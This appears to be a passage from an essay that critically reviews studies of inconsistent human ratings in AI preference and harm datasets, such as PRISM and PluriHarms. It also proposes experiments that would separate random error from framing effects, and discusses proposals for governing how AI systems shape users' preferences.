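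Ghafouri and colleagues assigned the categories partly by content. When they couldn't think of any reason to hold a preference about a reply, such as a routine greeting, they counted conflicting scores as a non-attitude. When a reply could reasonably seem either balanced or evasive, such as a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, they counted conflicting scores as a constructed preference. All 18 conflicts over generic remarks ended up as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 over subjective questions, values or tasks did. This pattern largely follows from the way they assigned the categories, though they cite it as support for them. The average gap between conflicting scores was similar in both categories, at 36.5 points for non-attitudes and 33.1 for constructed preferences.

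The person who scored the Kanye West answer 87 and 54 may have thought of different considerations each time, or may have had a stable opinion and used the scale loosely. The wording was the same both times, so the case can't show that a frame changed the score. The same reply can also deserve different scores in different conversations. Because the analysis covered only conflicting scores, it doesn't show how common each category is among ratings in general.

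Even the overall rate of conflict in PRISM is uncertain. The main analysis compared 683 pairs of scores that the same person gave to nearly identical items, and 20 percent were at least 15 points apart. In an appendix that applies the same similarity threshold to a much larger pool of pairs, the figure is 55 percent.

### Seven pairs of similar requests

The evidence on framing comes from a different dataset. For *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 Americans rated, from 0 to 100, how harmful it would be for an AI system to help with each of 150 requests. Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used a similarity score to find seven pairs of similar requests. People's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by at least 15 points 36 percent of the time. One researcher judged three of the pairs to be equivalent, and on these the ratings differed by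 more than 30 points 16.7 percent of the time.

| "Equivalent" pair | Average rating, first request | Average rating, second request | Ratings over 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Random error alone could produce gaps this large. If every rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between two ratings has a standard deviation of about 21 points, and about 16 percent of differences will exceed 30 points even if the wording has no effect. PluriHarms contains no repeated requests from which to estimate the actual random error. PRISM does contain repeats, but its raters scored how good a reply was, not how harmful a request was, so its repeat error can't meaningfully be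 subtracted from the gaps in PluriHarms.

The averages are more informative because random errors mostly cancel out across 90 or 100 people. Only the reactor pair shows a consistent shift. In the app pair, more than a fifth of people changed their rating by over 30 points, but the average hardly moved. Either these changes were mostly random, or the wording pushed different people in opposite directions.

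The shift in ratings between the two reactor requests may also have a good reason. Li and colleagues had an AI model write 11 versions of each original request, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two, so two similar requests may differ in harm by design. One reactor request is for ways to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other is for ways to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. A rater could reasonably imagine a saboteur in one case and a reckless operator in the other. Ghafouri and colleagues also reworded two pairs of requests for a survey of 15 people and found a clear shift in one pair, but the survey is too small to add much evidence.

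PluriHarms also contains evidence of stability. Given 100 of a person's ratings, the language model GPT-4.1 predicted the other 50 with an average error of about 20 points, compared with about 25 points when given only the group's average ratings. Individuals therefore have recognisable tendencies, at least within a session of about an hour, though one such tendency may be a habit of using high or low numbers.

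### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also asked whether inconsistency affects verdicts about safety. They split the PluriHarms raters into a more consistent and a less consistent half, and found that the more consistent half rated requests 13 points more harmful on average. They reported that in simulated panels of five raters, removing the inconsistent ones flipped the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of requests.

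The paper's appendix gives a lower count, with verdicts flipping on 17 of the 150 requests (11 percent) when the panels contained only consistent raters. Another 11 flips occurred when the panels contained only inconsistent raters. Together that makes 28 flips, or 18.7 percent of 150, which is close to the reported 18.6 percent.

"Inconsistent" here means that a person's ratings varied a lot within a topic, such as self-harm, compared with random selections of that person's ratings, not that they gave two answers to the same question. But the requests on a topic differed in how harmful they were, so someone who gave a harmless question about self-harm a 10 and a dangerous one a 90 would look less consistent than someone who gave both a 90.

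Raters who score near the top of the scale also have less room to vary. Ratings that average 50 out of 100 can have a standard deviation of up to 50, but ratings that average 90 can't have one above 30 (the square root of 90 × 10). Comparing each rater's variation with their own usual variation removes part of this problem, but not for a strict rater who uses the whole scale on most topics and rates nearly everything on the most dangerous topics close to 100.

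The link between consistency and strictness may therefore come partly from how the study measured consistency. If developers removed the less consistent half of these raters, their system would learn a stricter standard of harm, whether or not the removed raters had real opinions.

### Separating random error from framing

A better experiment would have the same raters judge both identical repeats and reworded requests in one study. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend collecting both for important datasets. In a simple version, everyone would rate a set of requests twice, a week or two apart. The second time, a random half of each person's requests would be replaced with equivalent wordings, and the rest would stay the same.

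If *σ* is the standard deviation of the random error, and *s<sub>f</sub>* and *s<sub>g</sub>* are a person's frame shifts under the two wordings, the average squared differences between the ratings should be

$$D_{\text{repeat}} = 2\sigma^2, \qquad D_{\text{reword}} = 2\sigma^2 + \overline{(s_f - s_g)^2}$$

Subtracting the figure for repeated requests from the figure for reworded requests leaves the effect of the wording. Suppose the figure is 450 for repeats, which corresponds to a random error of 15 points, and 650 for reworded requests. The wording accounts for the difference of 200. If the average rating is also 10 points higher under one wording, a shift that everyone shares accounts for 100 of this (10 squared), and differences in how individuals react account for the other 100.

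Real changes of mind between sessions should not distort the comparison, because they will affect both kinds of request. Memory could distort it, because people may recognise an identical request more easily and repeat their earlier score, which would make the wording seem more important than it is. A long gap with many other requests in between would help. At the end, the experimenters should ask people whether the two wordings mean the same thing, instead of leaving this to one researcher. The kidney data may already allow a limited version of this test, since the patients swapped sides in only some of the repeats.

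Even a clear effect of wording would fit both explanations of framing, constructed preferences and noisy access to stable values. To compare them, the experimenters could let people reconsider their conflicting ratings in two sessions weeks apart, as the Cornell students did with their investment choices, but start the second session with the other wording.

### Would a better model of noise be enough?

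Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that some reward models already estimate how reliable each rater is, or how much error each item attracts. They argue that these models are not enough, because non-attitudes and constructed preferences call for different remedies. A constructed preference reveals something about what a person cares about under a particular frame, while a non-attitude reveals nothing about their values. A model that treats both as noise of different sizes loses this distinction. The researchers also accept that someone who chooses A in 75 percent of contexts may have a weak preference that is worth training on.

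Ghafouri and colleagues' argument is strong when developers have one rating from each person under one wording, because no model can then separate the person's values from the effect of the wording. If developers repeat and reword their requests, a model could include a term for each wording, though it would still have to assume which wording, if any, is free of distortion. They also argue that inconsistency can't be ordinary noise because inconsistent raters are more permissive, but this depends on their questionable measure of consistency. They leave open whether filtering or reweighting the ratings would produce better reward models. They suggest having people rate specific qualities separately instead of giving an overall score, but this can itself change how much each quality counts.

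### Governing how preferences form

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, draw a more radical conclusion from the research on constructed preferences. If people form their preferences partly by using AI systems, they argue, developers should govern how a system influences people's future preferences as well as how it satisfies their current ones. Kanwal and Tran treat this as a control problem, in which a system's actions change both the world and the person who evaluates it. Asking someone for a rating also influences that person's preferences.

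Kanwal and Tran describe preferences as having layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and a sense of identity to abstract values, which tend to last longer. They think preferences should develop coherently, with good information and without manipulation, and in ways people would endorse on reflection. In one of their examples, YouTube's recommendations turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan over a weekend. The fan might rate every video highly, so a system that aimed only at high ratings would have succeeded. Kanwal and Tran would also ask whether the person endorses the change.

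The answer to that question could also depend on its wording. Coherence isn't a reliable sign of a good change either, since people in Ariely and colleagues' experiments gave prices that were consistent with one another but started from an arbitrary number. Developers would also need to know how much people's answers vary when no AI system is influencing them. Otherwise, they could mistake random error for influence, or dismiss real influence as noise. The kidney study provides one such baseline, for choices made over about two weeks.
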